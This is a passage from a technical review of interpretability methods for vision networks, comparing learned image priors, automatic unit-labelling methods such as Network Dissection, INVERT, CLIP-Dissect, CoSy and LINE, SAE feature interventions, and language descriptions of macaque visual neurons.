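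In a further experiment, they guided EnergyDPS by an SAE feature and, at the same time, by CLIP's estimate of how well the image matched a caption about a great white shark. As they increased the influence of the caption, the content of the images changed greatly, but the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. Zhou and colleagues present this as a warning against adding a second goal to the search. It applies equally to the prior, as the formula shows. If f(x) measures the match with the caption and η its weight, the images come from

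p(x) · exp(β aᵢ(x) + η f(x)) = [ p(x) · exp(η f(x)) ] · exp(β aᵢ(x)).

The bracket on the right is another prior. A generator that favoured sharks would produce the same images without a caption, and the activation would not show whether the sharks came from the caption or the generator.

This is the basis of the main objection to learned priors. Görgün and colleagues write that with a generative model, it is unclear which parts of an image come from the network under study. Zhou and colleagues accept that a prior based on natural images may miss evidence that matters to the network but looks unnatural. In Daujotas's icons, for example, features for fine compression artefacts left the picture almost unchanged. The same could happen with a medical classifier that relies on faint patterns from a particular scanner. A generator that has rarely produced those patterns would show a plausible organ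 without them, which would hide the classifier's reliance on them.

One argument for learned priors is that images made without them are often unreadable. CLIP recognised 3.9% of the MACO images for ViT-L-16, and people gave MACO's images for DINOv3 features an average score below 2, where 2 means "only a weak or vague hint" of a shared concept. MACO also makes assumptions, since it fixes the amount of coarse and fine detail. VITAL's references are a prior too, but a researcher can look at all 50 of them, which is impossible with Stable Diffusion's training set.

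The results for DenseNet121 support both sides. Görgün and colleagues also tested DeepInversion, an older method that raises the category score while matching simpler statistics of real images. DenseNet121 assigned all of the DeepInversion images and 99.9% of the VITAL images to the intended category, but CLIP recognised only 10% of the DeepInversion images, compared with 58.7% of the VITAL images. The VITAL images show much better what kind of photographs DenseNet121 normally sorts into a category, but they don't show that it would also accept the DeepInversion images.

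A researcher can get some idea of the prior's influence by varying it. With EnergyDPS, this means generating images at several values of β and with more than one diffusion model, and measuring the activation each time. Content that stays the same across very different generators is more likely to come from the unit. However, generators trained on similar photographs can share biases, so two of them may well add the same grass behind a tiger whether or not the unit responds to grass.

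## How do automatic methods label units with concepts?

Someone viewing a prototypical image has to work out which part of it matters. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, give this as their reason for labelling units automatically, and contrast their method with earlier work that generated prototypical images by learning to invert features. Labelling methods get their candidate concepts from different sources, which limit the labels each method can return.

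### Comparing activation maps with masks

Network Dissection labels convolutional channels. Its probing set, Broden, combines several datasets and covers more than a thousand scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, and one pixel can have several, so a black pixel on a cat's leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

The method runs all the Broden images through the network and finds the activation that a channel exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the whole dataset. It then enlarges each activation map to the size of the image and marks the pixels above that threshold. The result is a mask of where the channel is highly active. For each concept, the score is the intersection over union (IoU):

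IoU = pixels in both masks / pixels in at least one mask,

with both counts added up over all images. Suppose the mask for the striped-fur channel covers 200 pixels, the mask for "tiger" covers 300, and 100 pixels are in both. The union is then 200 + 300 − 100 = 400 pixels, and the IoU is 100/400 = 0.25.

Bau and colleagues call a channel a detector if its best IoU with any concept exceeds 0.04, and label it with that concept. This threshold is easy to pass for concepts of moderate size. For example, two 1,000-pixel masks pass if they share 77 pixels. For very large concepts, however, it may be impossible to pass. The channel's mask covers about 0.5% of the dataset, so if a concept covers 12.5%, the IoU can't exceed 0.5/12.5 = 0.04 even when the channel is active only on that concept. The exact limit varies because the sums include only images with labels of the same type, but a channel that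 detects sky well could still fail.

To check the labels, Bau and colleagues showed people 15 images with the most activating regions highlighted and asked whether a phrase described most of them. They tested units from an AlexNet trained to recognise places, and included only those for which people had agreed with an earlier human description. In the fifth convolutional layer, people accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human ones. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. Bau and colleagues explain that Broden has too few colours and textures to describe the early units well.

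Network Dissection also tested whether it is meaningful to label single units. It replaced the 256 channels of the fifth layer with random mixtures of those channels, using a rotation that preserves all the information in the layer. The number of different concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. A label is therefore informative about the unit, since most arbitrary directions in the same layer wouldn't have received one.

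### Ranking whole images

Drawing masks takes a lot of work. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) introduces INVERT, which instead requires only a list of the concepts in each image. It works for any unit that yields one number per image, and measures how well that number separates images with a concept from images without it.

The measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). If every image with the concept is paired with every image without it, the AUC is the share of pairs in which the image with the concept has the higher activation. Suppose three images of striped fur have activations of 5, 4 and 1, and two other images have activations of 3 and 2. The activations of 5 and 4 are each higher than both 3 and 2, while 1 is lower than both, so the AUC is 4 out of 6 pairs, or about 0.67. The AUC is 1 when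 every image with the concept has a higher activation than every image without it, and about 0.5 when activations are random.

Bykov and colleagues mostly use the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. The candidate labels are the 1,000 category names and 473 broader terms such as "truck". INVERT can combine these with AND, OR and NOT. Trying every combination would be far too slow, so the method keeps the best few at each length and extends those. For one ResNet18 unit, it returned "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck", with an AUC of 0.96. When Bykov and colleagues required the label to cover at least 1% of the photographs, it returned a broader combination of public transport and motor vehicles, excluding cars, with an AUC of 0.82.

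Even with an AUC of 0.96, most of the images that activate the unit strongly could show something other than the three vehicle categories, which make up only 150 of the 50,000 photographs. On average, 4% of the other photographs, or about 2,000, activate the unit more strongly than a photograph from these categories does.

INVERT also reports a p-value, the probability that a difference in activations at least this large would arise by chance. This helps to rule out very poor labels, but it is weak support for the chosen label because INVERT picks the best of 1,473 candidates. At the usual 5% level, about 74 of them would be expected to pass even for a unit with random activations.

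Output units provide a clearer test because their correct labels are the category names. INVERT correctly labelled 73% to 87% of the output units in three ImageNet classifiers, compared with about 19% for Network Dissection. The comparison disadvantages Network Dissection, which is designed for activation maps and precise masks. These output units give only one number per image, and the masks were rectangles around the objects.

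A unit's label also depends heavily on the candidate concepts. INVERT labelled a ResNet18 unit "African chameleon". When Bykov and colleagues added 50 photographs with Chinese watermarks and 50 with Latin ones to the probing set, the label changed to "Chinese text" and the AUC rose to 0.99, although the network was the same. The unit has one of the three largest weights for the "carton" category, so the original label would have hidden a flaw in the classifier, which uses Chinese text as evidence for cartons.

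### Word lists and trained captioners

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) removes the need for labelled images. It uses CLIP to measure how well each image in the probing set matches each word on a list, usually the 20,000 most common English words. It also records the unit's activation on each image, and chooses the word whose matches best fit the pattern of activations.

Comparing the two lists of numbers by cosine similarity works badly, probably because it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the unit. The best of the four measures they tried scores a word t as

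Σ log[ 1 + m(x) · (p(t | x) − 1) ] − λ log p(t),

where the sum runs over the probing images x. Here m(x) is the estimated probability that x belongs among the unit's strongly activating images, and p(t | x) is the probability of the word given the image, according to CLIP. An image with m(x) = 0 adds log 1 = 0, so it has no effect. An image with m(x) = 1 adds log p(t | x), which is a large penalty if the word fits badly. The last term favours words that rarely fit, so that a word suiting almost any photograph doesn't win every time.

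The method can label the units of five ResNet50 layers in four minutes, and Oikarinen and Weng judged 65.5% of the labels for 500 random units to be a good match. But the labels depend heavily on the candidate words and the probing images. To measure this, they compared the labels for ResNet50's output units with the category names, using a language network that scores similarity of meaning. The average similarity was 0.42 with 3,000 candidate words, 0.53 with 20,000, and 0.97 with the category names themselves as candidates. For hidden units, nobody can supply the right candidates in advance. With the 20,000 words, replacing the ImageNet probing photographs with the small images of CIFAR-100 reduced the average similarity from 0.53 to 0.37.

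MILAN, by Hernandez and colleagues (2022), produces free text, so it needs no word list. As Oikarinen and Weng describe it, people wrote descriptions of the images that most activate certain units, and a captioning network learned to generate similar descriptions for new sets of images. MILAN therefore depends on the human descriptions and may do worse on units unlike those they cover. In the examples Oikarinen and Weng examined, its descriptions were sometimes very accurate but often too general or wrong.

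### Testing a label with generated images

These methods are hard to compare on hidden units, where no correct answer is available. Asking people whether a label fits the most activating photographs only tests whether it describes those photographs. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) instead tests a label by giving it to a text-to-image model, running the generated images through the network, and comparing the unit's activations with those for a control set of ordinary photographs.

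CoSy reports two scores. The AUC is calculated as in INVERT, with generated images in place of photographs that contain the concept. The mean activation difference (MAD) is

MAD = (mean for generated images − mean for control images) / standard deviation for control images.

If the control images have a mean activation of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, and the generated images have a mean of 7, the MAD is 3. The MAD can keep rising after the AUC has reached 1, so the two scores complement each other.

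Kopf and colleagues first tried the test on output units. The average AUC in all four classifiers was 0.98 or 0.99 with the correct category names as labels, and between 0.44 and 0.49 with random category names. They then labelled 50 hidden units near the end of each of six networks. CLIP-Dissect's average AUC ranged from 0.78 to 0.95 and INVERT's from 0.73 to 0.96, while MILAN's never exceeded 0.65. INVERT may have an advantage because it chooses its labels by AUC. In ResNet18, labels for earlier layers generally scored lower than labels for later ones.

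However, a low score can result from either a poor label or a text-to-image model's difficulty in drawing it. MILAN often gave labels such as "white areas" or "similar patterns", which are hard for these models to draw. Kopf and colleagues respond that a good label should be understandable to people, so this difficulty partly reflects the quality of the label. That seems right for "similar patterns", but "white areas" could be a clear and accurate description of a simple detector. Difficulty in drawing labels may also explain some of the low scores in early layers, whose units tend to respond to colours and textures.

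A high score is easier to interpret, but it shows only that images of the labelled concept activate the unit, and other concepts may activate it too. If the striped-fur channel had the label "Siberian tiger", nearly every generated image would activate it strongly and the AUC would be close to 1, even though tabby cats and striped blankets also activate the channel.

The choice of generator and prompt also matters. Kopf and colleagues compared images from two generators and five prompts with real photographs of the same concepts. Detailed prompts for close-ups worked best for objects, but plain prompts such as "photo of" worked better for scenes. They chose Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) and used a different prompt for networks trained on scenes.

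### Using images that fail to activate the unit

A label based on the most activating images may describe the tall grass around the tigers instead of the striped fur. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with contrastive images, an idea from an earlier method called FALCON. For each strongly activating photograph, the method looks among the photographs that activate the unit less than average and picks the most similar one, according to CLIP. For the striped-fur channel, this might be a lion in the same kind of grass.

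They use the pairs in two ways. First, they show both sets to a vision-language model and ask what is present only in the activating set. Across 200 SAE features with three labels each, this produced 529 different labels on average, compared with 390 when the model saw only the activating images. Second, they remove the shared content from the embeddings before choosing a label. If φ⁺ is the embedding of an activating photograph and φ⁻ that of its contrastive partner, both with length 1, the adjusted embedding is

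v = φ⁺ − γ ⟨φ⁺, φ⁻⟩ φ⁻,

where ⟨φ⁺, φ⁻⟩ is their inner product and γ sets how much to remove. Suppose that embeddings have only two dimensions, one for spider webs and one for spiders. A photograph of a spider in its web might have the embedding (0.6, 0.8), so "spider" fits better than "web". If the contrastive photograph shows just a spider, its embedding is (0, 1) and the inner product is 0.8. With γ = 1, the result is (0.6, 0), and the label becomes "web". With γ = 0.5, it is (0.6, 0.4), and "web" still wins.

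For one SAE feature in the study, other methods chose the label "spider" or "garden spider", but images generated from those labels hardly activated it. Contrastive Semantic Projection chose "spider web", and images generated from that label activated the feature strongly. The method can also remove too much. Another feature responded to elephants, and its contrastive images showed other animals in a similar landscape. With γ = 1, the subtraction removed most of what the word "elephant" shares with other animals, and the label became "elephant tree", a plant. Setting γ to 0.5 gave "African elephant".

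The method requires CLIP or a similar model, a list of candidate words, and a probing set that includes suitable contrastive images. In tests on a network for skin lesions, the activating and contrastive images were very alike, with an average similarity of 0.96. Full subtraction gave worse labels than CLIP-Dissect, even though the contrastive images came from the same medical dataset. The best result in this test came from combining γ = 0.5 with labels that a vision-language model proposed from both sets of images.

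### Several labels for one unit

A polysemantic unit may need more than one label. PRISM, a 2025 framework, gives several descriptions of a single feature. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) cites it as a method for language models. For vision networks, *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes SIEVE, which forms several hypotheses and then tests each with generated images.

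SIEVE first checks whether a unit responds selectively by dividing the 99th percentile of its activations by the median. It drops the unit if the ratio is below a threshold, usually 10. For each remaining unit, it takes the 20 most activating photographs, crops each to its most activating region, and sorts the crops into clusters. It then uses CLIP to select the two best phrases for each cluster from a fixed list.

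SIEVE tests a phrase by generating images from it and calculating the activation rate, which is the share of those images that activate the unit more strongly than 99% of the probing photographs do. For one ResNet18 unit, SIEVE kept a phrase about a curly, dense coat, whose images had a rate of 0.98, and discarded another phrase suggested by the same photographs, whose images had a rate of 0.26.

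On ResNet50, Ji and colleagues report a mean activation rate of 86% for SIEVE and 58% for CLIP-Dissect with the same word list. Only 1% of probing photographs pass the threshold, so both figures are far above chance. But SIEVE discards every label with a rate below the average and then recalculates the average. If four labels had rates of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, their average would be 0.55, and discarding the bottom two would raise it to 0.85 without improving any label. Ji and colleagues don't say whether they filtered the other methods' labels the same way.

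The gain is easier to judge from their own experiments, where SIEVE's rate without verification was 73%. That is still well above CLIP-Dissect's, though part of the lead may come from dropping units without clear preferences. For output units, where the right answers are known, SIEVE's labels were only slightly closer to the category names (0.455 against 0.446 on the measure of similarity in meaning). Verification helps remove bad labels, but it can't add a phrase missing from the list.

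### Letting a language model propose concepts

LINE, by Zaigrajew and colleagues, uses the results of such tests to look for better labels. It starts with ten ImageNet category names for each unit: the five whose photographs activate it most, and five chosen at random. A text-to-image model generates five images for each name, and the unit's mean activation on these images becomes the name's score. A language model is then given the list of names and scores and proposes a new concept, which is scored the same way. After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a more general concept that covers the three highest-scoring ones. The concept with the highest score becomes the label.

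Zaigrajew and colleagues trace the process for a unit in a ResNet50 trained to recognise places. "Pool table" had the highest initial score, 0.88, followed by "dumbbell" at 0.72 and "barbell" at 0.62. The language model first generated "parallel bars", which was already on the list with a score of 0.35, and then "flat surface", which scored 0.11. Its third concept, "weightlifting", scored 1.46, far above any later concept. The final summary, "table-based exercise", scored 0.66.

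The example also shows some weaknesses. Three of the ten proposals repeated names already on the list, although the instructions forbade this. The proposals after "weightlifting" were mostly other words for bars and weights, and none returned to what pool tables might have in common with gyms. One proposal was "weighted axis", which a text-to-image model is unlikely to draw sensibly, so its low score is very weak evidence about the unit.

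In LINE, the language model supplied the winning label for 25% of units on average, and one of the initial category names won for the rest. LINE needs no fixed vocabulary beyond those names and no access to the network's weights, but the language model must propose the right concept and the image generator must be able to depict it. Zaigrajew and colleagues expect this to be a problem for medical and satellite images.

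Like DEXTER, LINE looks for words whose generated images activate a unit. It uses only activation scores, not gradients, so it can work with any generator. The images generated from its best label can also serve as prototypical images. On average, they activated units more strongly than DEXTER's images, but often less strongly than DiffExplainer's.

### Describing what a unit causes

The methods described so far all look for concepts that activate a unit. Ferrando and colleagues (2026) instead have a language model describe the effect of steering. Daujotas had earlier used both kinds of evidence, giving Gemini the icons of steered features along with the photographs that activate them most.

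Labelling by steering describes how later layers use a unit, rather than what activates it. If raising the striped-fur channel made a network treat a plain picture as a tiger, "tiger" would be a fair description of the channel's effect, even if blankets activate it as often as tigers do. The method needs no word list, but it does need a suitable steering strength and a language model that can recognise and describe the effect.

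### Current results

In the most recent comparison on CoSy, Zaigrajew and colleagues labelled 100 units in each of six networks. They included Describe-and-Dissect (DnD), which captions crops of strongly activating images and uses a language model to summarise the captions. They also tested LINE with a different image generator, FLUX, and a version of LINE that picks the best of the ten initial names without using the language model to propose more.

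The last column of the table comes from a test that uses photographs instead of generated images. SigLIP, a network similar to CLIP, estimates how well each of thousands of photographs matches the label. The score is the correlation between these estimates and the unit's activations.

| Method | AUC | MAD | Correlation on photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.95 | 3.71 | 0.047 |
| LINE with FLUX | 0.93 | 3.41 | 0.046 |
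| LINE, initial names only | 0.90 | 3.01 | 0.045 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.84 | 2.74 | 0.024 |
| INVERT | 0.82 | 1.81 | 0.024 |
| DnD | 0.76 | 2.06 | 0.041 |

LINE has the best average on every measure, but some of its lead on CoSy comes from using the same image generator as the test. LINE selects labels whose SDXL images activate the unit, and CoSy also scores labels by whether their SDXL images activate it. With FLUX, LINE's AUC falls to 0.93, while its correlation on photographs hardly changes. LINE still beats the older methods, so the shared generator explains only a small part of the difference.

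When LINE is limited to its initial names, it chooses from the same ImageNet categories as INVERT but has an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.82 for INVERT. Much of LINE's advantage over INVERT therefore comes from how it scores the candidates rather than from the language model's proposals. On photographs, those proposals raise the correlation only from 0.045 to 0.047.

CLIP-Dissect and INVERT also do worse in the new comparison than in the original CoSy paper from 2024. For example, CLIP-Dissect's AUC on the ResNet50 trained on ImageNet fell from 0.95 to 0.87. The units are different, but the word lists probably matter more, because Kopf and colleagues had added the networks' own category names and Zaigrajew and colleagues removed them. A software bug that affected the two transformer networks lowered DnD's average. DnD's labels had higher correlations than LINE's on photographs of places.

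Bouanani and colleagues report an AUC of 0.87 for Contrastive Semantic Projection with an ordinary word list, and 0.90 when a vision-language model adds candidates based on contrastive images. CLIP-Dissect scored 0.84 and 0.88 in the same two settings. These figures can't be compared directly with those in the table, because Bouanani and colleagues used different control images and chose the units with the highest average activations. Ji and colleagues give no CoSy scores for SIEVE.

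The correlations in the table are low. A correlation of 0.047 means that the label accounts for about 0.2% of the variation in a unit's activation across photographs, at least when the match between label and photograph is measured with SigLIP. Bouanani and colleagues found correlations between 0.23 and 0.28 for their more active units, which still leaves most of the variation unexplained. A label can therefore score 0.95 on CoSy and still predict the unit's activation on an ordinary photograph poorly. Zaigrajew and colleagues add that neither the AUC nor the MAD passes all the sanity checks that other researchers have since proposed for such measures.

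Zaigrajew and colleagues also used an image-editing model to remove the object named in the label from real photographs, leaving the rest of the scene in place. Removing a volcano from one photograph and a steam train from another reduced the activation of the corresponding units almost to zero. This is good evidence that the object mattered in those photographs, since the background remained. But the editing model sometimes failed to remove the object or changed other things as well, and some edited images had a different resolution, which may have lowered the activation by itself. The researchers therefore had to inspect the edited images by hand.

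## What do generated images show that labels miss, and the reverse?

Even the best automatic labels poorly predict a unit's activation on ordinary photographs. Some are wrong, but words may also leave out things a picture would show.

### The case for images

A generated image can show a property that the labelling vocabulary has no word for. Daujotas's first SAE had about 58,000 features that were ever active, while CLIP-Dissect usually chooses from 20,000 words. If every feature got one of those words, at least 38,000 features would repeat a word already given to another. Whole-sentence labels avoid this limit, but the writer still needs words for the property. Most people can see that two birds have different speckling on the breast, but few could describe the difference well enough for someone else to sort photographs by it.

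Generated images can also separate properties that occur together. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) describes two SAE features that are active on nearly the same photographs and in nearly the same places. Their most activating photographs and heat maps of the active regions don't show how they differ. When Gu and colleagues changed each feature and turned the result back into an image, one feature affected whether a pattern was present and the other affected how dense it was. A sentence could describe this difference, but a labelling method that uses only the photographs can't discover it. The advantage therefore comes as much from changing the features as from producing an image.

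Someone still has to interpret the generated image. Two people can see the same orange and black bands in the image for the striped-fur channel and disagree about how the channel would respond to a zebra. Automatic methods often give this task to a vision-language model, which can also misread the image.

### The case for labels

A label is already an interpretation, so it is easy to use and test. A researcher can search thousands of labels for "wheel", or count how many concepts a layer covers. Bau and colleagues could report that random mixing reduced the number of distinct concepts by 80% only because every detector had a label from the same list. A researcher can also use a label to predict whether a neuron will respond to a new image, by checking whether the image contains the concept. One prototypical image doesn't allow such a prediction until somebody decides how far a new image may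 differ from it.

A sentence can also state which features don't matter to a neuron, such as background colour. Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, describe a neuron in a monkey's visual cortex that responds to glossy, eye-like shapes against backgrounds of various colours. Images generated from its description showed the eye-like shapes but didn't fully reproduce the variety of backgrounds. Any single picture has to give the background some colour, and a viewer may mistake that colour for part of what the neuron responds to.

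An SAE with 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs of features, far too many to compare by eye. But a program can compare generated images through their embeddings just as it compares labels, so the need to compare units is not a strong reason to prefer labels. Labels are more useful after the units have been grouped, when a researcher wants to know what the members of a group have in common.

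### Changing a feature in parts of a photograph

Gu and colleagues call their method RecSAEI, short for Reconstructive SAE Intervention. It edits a photograph's activations much as Daujotas does, but separately for each patch of the image. For a 256 by 256 photograph, the vision transformers in this study compute a list of 1,024 activations, h, for each of 256 patches. An SAE rewrites each list as 16,384 features, of which about 32 are active. To change feature k, RecSAEI computes

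h′ = h + (γ − 1) zₖ wₖ,

where zₖ is the feature's activation at that patch, wₖ is the direction that the feature contributes to the rebuilt activations, and γ sets the size of the change. With γ = 1, nothing changes. With γ = 0, the edit removes the feature's contribution, and with γ = 2 it doubles it. If the feature has an activation of 4, these last two settings add −4wₖ and +4wₖ. As in Daujotas's method, the SAE's own reconstruction error doesn't enter the edit.

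Changing every patch could alter parts of the picture that have little to do with the feature. RecSAEI therefore ranks the patches by activation and edits the smallest group that accounts for at least 80% of the total activation, with a minimum of four patches. Suppose a feature is active at five patches, with activations of 10, 5, 3, 1 and 1. The first three account for 90% of the total, but RecSAEI also edits the fourth to meet the minimum and leaves the fifth unchanged.

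The edit changes activations just before the network's last layer. They then pass through that layer, and RAEv2, a decoder from a representation autoencoder, turns the result into an image. The last layer passes information between patches, so an edit can still change the image outside the chosen group of patches. Gu and colleagues prefer this decoder to a diffusion model because they think repeated denoising makes it less certain that a visible change comes from the feature. They use existing decoders for two vision networks, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2.

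In one example, a feature seemed to respond to pale tail feathers in photographs of birds. The photographs with the highest and lowest activations also differed in the tail's position and prominence, and in whether the bird was flying. In the reconstructions, increasing the feature turned the tail a brighter white. Increasing another feature produced more green herbs in several different photographs.

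### Predicting which photograph activates a feature more

Gu and colleagues used a prediction test to measure whether such images help. GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI language model that accepts images, was given an explanation of a feature and two photographs that were not part of the explanation. It had to choose the photograph that activated the feature more. Random guessing would be right half the time.

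The test uses two collections of bird photographs (NABirds and CUB), one of cars, and ImageNet. For each combination of dataset and vision network, 1,000 features were chosen at random, after removing those that were never active, active too often, or active largely on backgrounds. Each feature has five pairs of photographs, which gives 5,000 pairs per combination. The photographs in a pair are more alike, according to the vision network, than 99% of random pairs, but the feature's activation on one must be less than 15% of its activation on the other. A vague explanation such as "a bird" is therefore of little use.

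The table shows the percentage of correct answers for DINOv3 features. "Top" images are photographs with high activations, with coloured overlays marking the active regions. "Bottom" images are photographs with low activations. The interventions are reconstructions of the top images with the feature reduced and increased.

| Explanation | NABirds | CUB | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 62.8 | 59.0 | 61.5 | 74.1 |
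| Top images | 66.3 | 64.3 | 67.4 | 74.7 |
| Top images and interventions | 68.2 | 65.4 | 68.4 | 71.4 |
| Top and bottom images | 73.0 | 70.3 | 73.2 | 76.9 |
| Top and bottom images and interventions | 74.8 | 71.4 | 74.3 | 76.2 |

Adding interventions to the top and bottom images improved the results on all three specialised datasets for both DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, with gains of 1.3 to 1.6 points for SigLIP 2. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by 0.7 points for DINOv3 and rose by 0.4 for SigLIP 2. Gu and colleagues give no error bars. If the 5,000 pairs were independent, each figure would have a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the ImageNet differences could easily be chance. The gains on the specialised datasets are also small, but they appear in all six comparisons.

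The interventions had their largest effect for DINOv3 on ImageNet, where adding them to the top images alone lowered accuracy from 74.7% to 71.4%. Gu and colleagues point out that ImageNet's broad categories make the higher-activating photograph easier to identify, which may explain why the interventions help less there, but not why they would lower GPT-5.6-Terra's accuracy.

Real photographs with low activations (bottom images) helped far more than generated images (interventions) did. On NABirds, adding bottom images to the top images raised accuracy by 6.7 points, while adding interventions raised it by 1.9. Bottom images also take much less computation because they require no decoder. For a researcher with time for only one addition, bottom images are the better choice.

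### How much do the generated images contribute?

The test never uses generated images alone, so it doesn't show how much someone would learn from them without the photographs. It also lacks a control in which the reconstructions change an unrelated feature, so we can't tell whether the gain depends on seeing the right change or just on seeing extra versions of the same photographs.

Part of the gain may also come from the coloured overlays that mark active regions. The published instructions for all three kinds of evidence mention the overlays, but those for top and bottom images alone don't, so GPT-5.6-Terra may have seen them only in the first case. The way regions are marked does affect accuracy. In a smaller test on 200 NABirds features, accuracy with top images was 70.6% with overlays and 67.0% with coloured outlines.

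The comparison with text is less fair than it looks in the table, because GPT-5.6-Terra saw only the top images when it wrote each text and had to fit the text into one concise sentence. In an additional experiment on 200 NABirds features, Gu and colleagues had it write a sentence from each kind of evidence, then compared showing that sentence with showing the evidence itself.

| Evidence | Sentence written from it | Images shown directly |
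|---|---|---|
| Top images | 62.9 | 63.4 |
| Top images and interventions | 64.7 | 65.4 |
| Top and bottom images | 67.3 | 69.4 |
| Top and bottom images and interventions | 67.1 | 72.9 |

A sentence written from the top images alone was almost as good as the images themselves. A sentence written from both the top and bottom images scored 67.3%, compared with 63.4% for looking at the top images directly. The choice of images shown to the explainer therefore matters at least as much as whether the explanation is in words or pictures.

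The gap between verbal and image explanations grows with more evidence. Once the writer had seen bottom images, the interventions no longer improved its sentence, but they raised the accuracy of the image explanation by 3.5 points. Gu and colleagues suggest that one sentence is too short to describe everything the images show. A simpler possibility is that the writer has to choose which details to mention before seeing the test photographs, while someone with the images can go back and check a detail that turns out to matter. Longer descriptions might close much of the gap, but the experiment didn't include any.

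Each result comes from 1,000 pairs, and the choice of features clearly affects the scores. Top images with overlays scored 63.4% here but 70.6% in the test of overlays, although both tests used 200 NABirds features and DINOv3. This 7.2-point gap is larger than any gap between words and pictures in the table. Adding interventions to top images had a more consistent effect, raising scores by 2.0 points in one test and 1.5 in the other.

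Gu and colleagues also measured how well CLIP matches the sentences to the images and how well the regions the sentences describe overlap with the active ones, two older ways of scoring labels. The CLIP scores were between 0.202 and 0.204 for all four kinds of evidence, and the overlap scores did not consistently improve. An automatic measure can therefore miss differences between labels that affect how well they predict activations.

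The method's main weakness is that its edits often fail to change the chosen feature as intended. Gu and colleagues checked this by feeding the edited images back through the vision network and the SAE. Single patch features changed as intended in 64.4% of cases. In the rest, the feature stayed the same or moved in the wrong direction. This may be one reason why the interventions add so little to the test. Comparing accuracy between features that pass the check and features that fail it would help to settle this, but Gu and colleagues don't report that comparison.

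### Features that summarise the whole image

DINOv3 also keeps one extra list of activations, a summary that gathers information from all the patches and is closer to what the network uses for predictions. An SAE can find features in this summary, but the decoder takes only patches as input, so it can't show what happens when a summary feature changes. RecSAEI works around this by finding patch features that influence the summary feature.

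For each patch p, it calculates gₚ, the direction in which changing the patch's activations would increase the summary feature fastest. The influence of patch feature k is then

qₚₖ = gₚ · wₖ,

and its score is the sum of |zₚₖ qₚₖ| over the most influential patches. A feature scores highly only if it is both influential and present in the photograph. Suppose that one patch feature has an influence of 0.5 but an activation of 0, and another has an influence of 0.1 and an activation of 30. The first scores 0 and the second scores 3. RecSAEI selects the highest-scoring features and moves the patches along a combination of their directions.

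The selection works badly if it doesn't require a feature to be present. When Gu and colleagues ranked 128 patch features by influence alone, 96% of them were inactive in the selected region. Edits along those directions became unstable as they grew stronger.

A more direct approach is to move each patch along gₚ itself. This has a large effect inside the network, but the effect is lost when the patches are decoded into an image. In one comparison, it raised the summary feature by 342.5 before decoding, but once the image was encoded again, the feature was 18.5 lower than at the start. With an edit of the same size, RecSAEI's combination of 128 patch features raised it by 91.1 before decoding and 31.9 after re-encoding. Overall, summary features moved in the intended direction in 87.0% of cases.

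The resulting images can show specific changes. One summary feature gradually turned a bird's neck from brown to grey with black spots, and another made car headlights taller and brighter. These images are more reliable than those for single patch features, but they show the combined effect of many patch features. In three examples, the highest-scoring patch feature was most active away from the object, and changing it alone altered nearly the whole picture. Neither a label such as "grey spotted neck" nor the picture alone would reveal this dependence on the background, which Gu and colleagues found only by examining the patch features separately.

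### Describing a monkey's neurons in words

The bird features suggest that a one-sentence label can leave out much of what a feature responds to. Lad and colleagues provide some of the strongest evidence for the opposite view, using neurons from two areas of the macaque visual cortex. Neurons in V1, an early area, respond to simple patterns such as edges at a particular angle, while those in V4, a later area, respond to combinations of shape, colour and texture.

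Lad and colleagues could not show a monkey a million photographs, so they used digital twins, which are networks trained to predict how each recorded neuron responds to an image. They kept the 438 V1 neurons and 205 V4 neurons whose responses the twins predicted well enough. These were 84% of the recorded neurons in V1 but only 52% in V4, so the results may not hold for neurons that are harder to predict.

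For each neuron, Lad and colleagues ran 1.2 million ImageNet photographs through the twin and selected the 15 with the highest predicted responses. If the neuron was active enough at rest for a drop to be meaningful, they also took the 15 with the lowest. Gemini 3.0 Pro, a language model that accepts images, had written a detailed caption for each photograph. It then used only these captions to describe what raises or lowers the neuron's response, including properties that can vary freely. They gave it captions instead of pictures for this step because such models compare many texts more reliably than many images.

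To test a description, Gemini turned it into 15 prompts, and the image generator Imagen 4.0 generated images from them. Lad and colleagues then shifted and resized each image slightly, and rotated it to any angle, to find the strongest predicted response. This search was necessary because the descriptions usually captured what a neuron responds to but not its exact position, size or angle. The table gives the percentage of neurons whose best image passed the threshold, with the same search applied to random photographs for comparison.

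| Area and aim | Threshold among photographs | Images from descriptions | Random photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4, raise the response | above 95% | 96.1 | 8.8 |
| V4, lower the response | below 95% | 97.6 | 13.3 |
| V1, raise the response | above 95% | 96.1 | 8.1 |
| V1, lower the response | below 95% | 56.6 | 23.5 |

The random photographs probably had fewer chances to exceed the 95% threshold than the generated images did. Since 5% of photographs exceed it, the chance that at least one of 15 independent photographs does is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%, even without any rotation. The reported 8.8% is much closer to the 5% expected from a single photograph. The results at a stricter threshold are more convincing. Images generated from the descriptions exceeded 99% of photographs for 84.4% of V4 neurons and 80.6% of V1 neurons, while 15 random photographs would do so for about 14%, before any benefit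 from the search. The descriptions therefore clearly contain information about what raises the response.

The 56.6% for lowering the response in V1 is hardly better than the 54% expected from 15 random photographs. Lad and colleagues suggest that one description may not cover the many ways an image can fail to match a V1 neuron's preference, and that language models and image generators handle exact angles and fine spacing poorly. The second problem is a limit of current labelling systems but not necessarily of language, since "an edge at 37 degrees" is a clear description.

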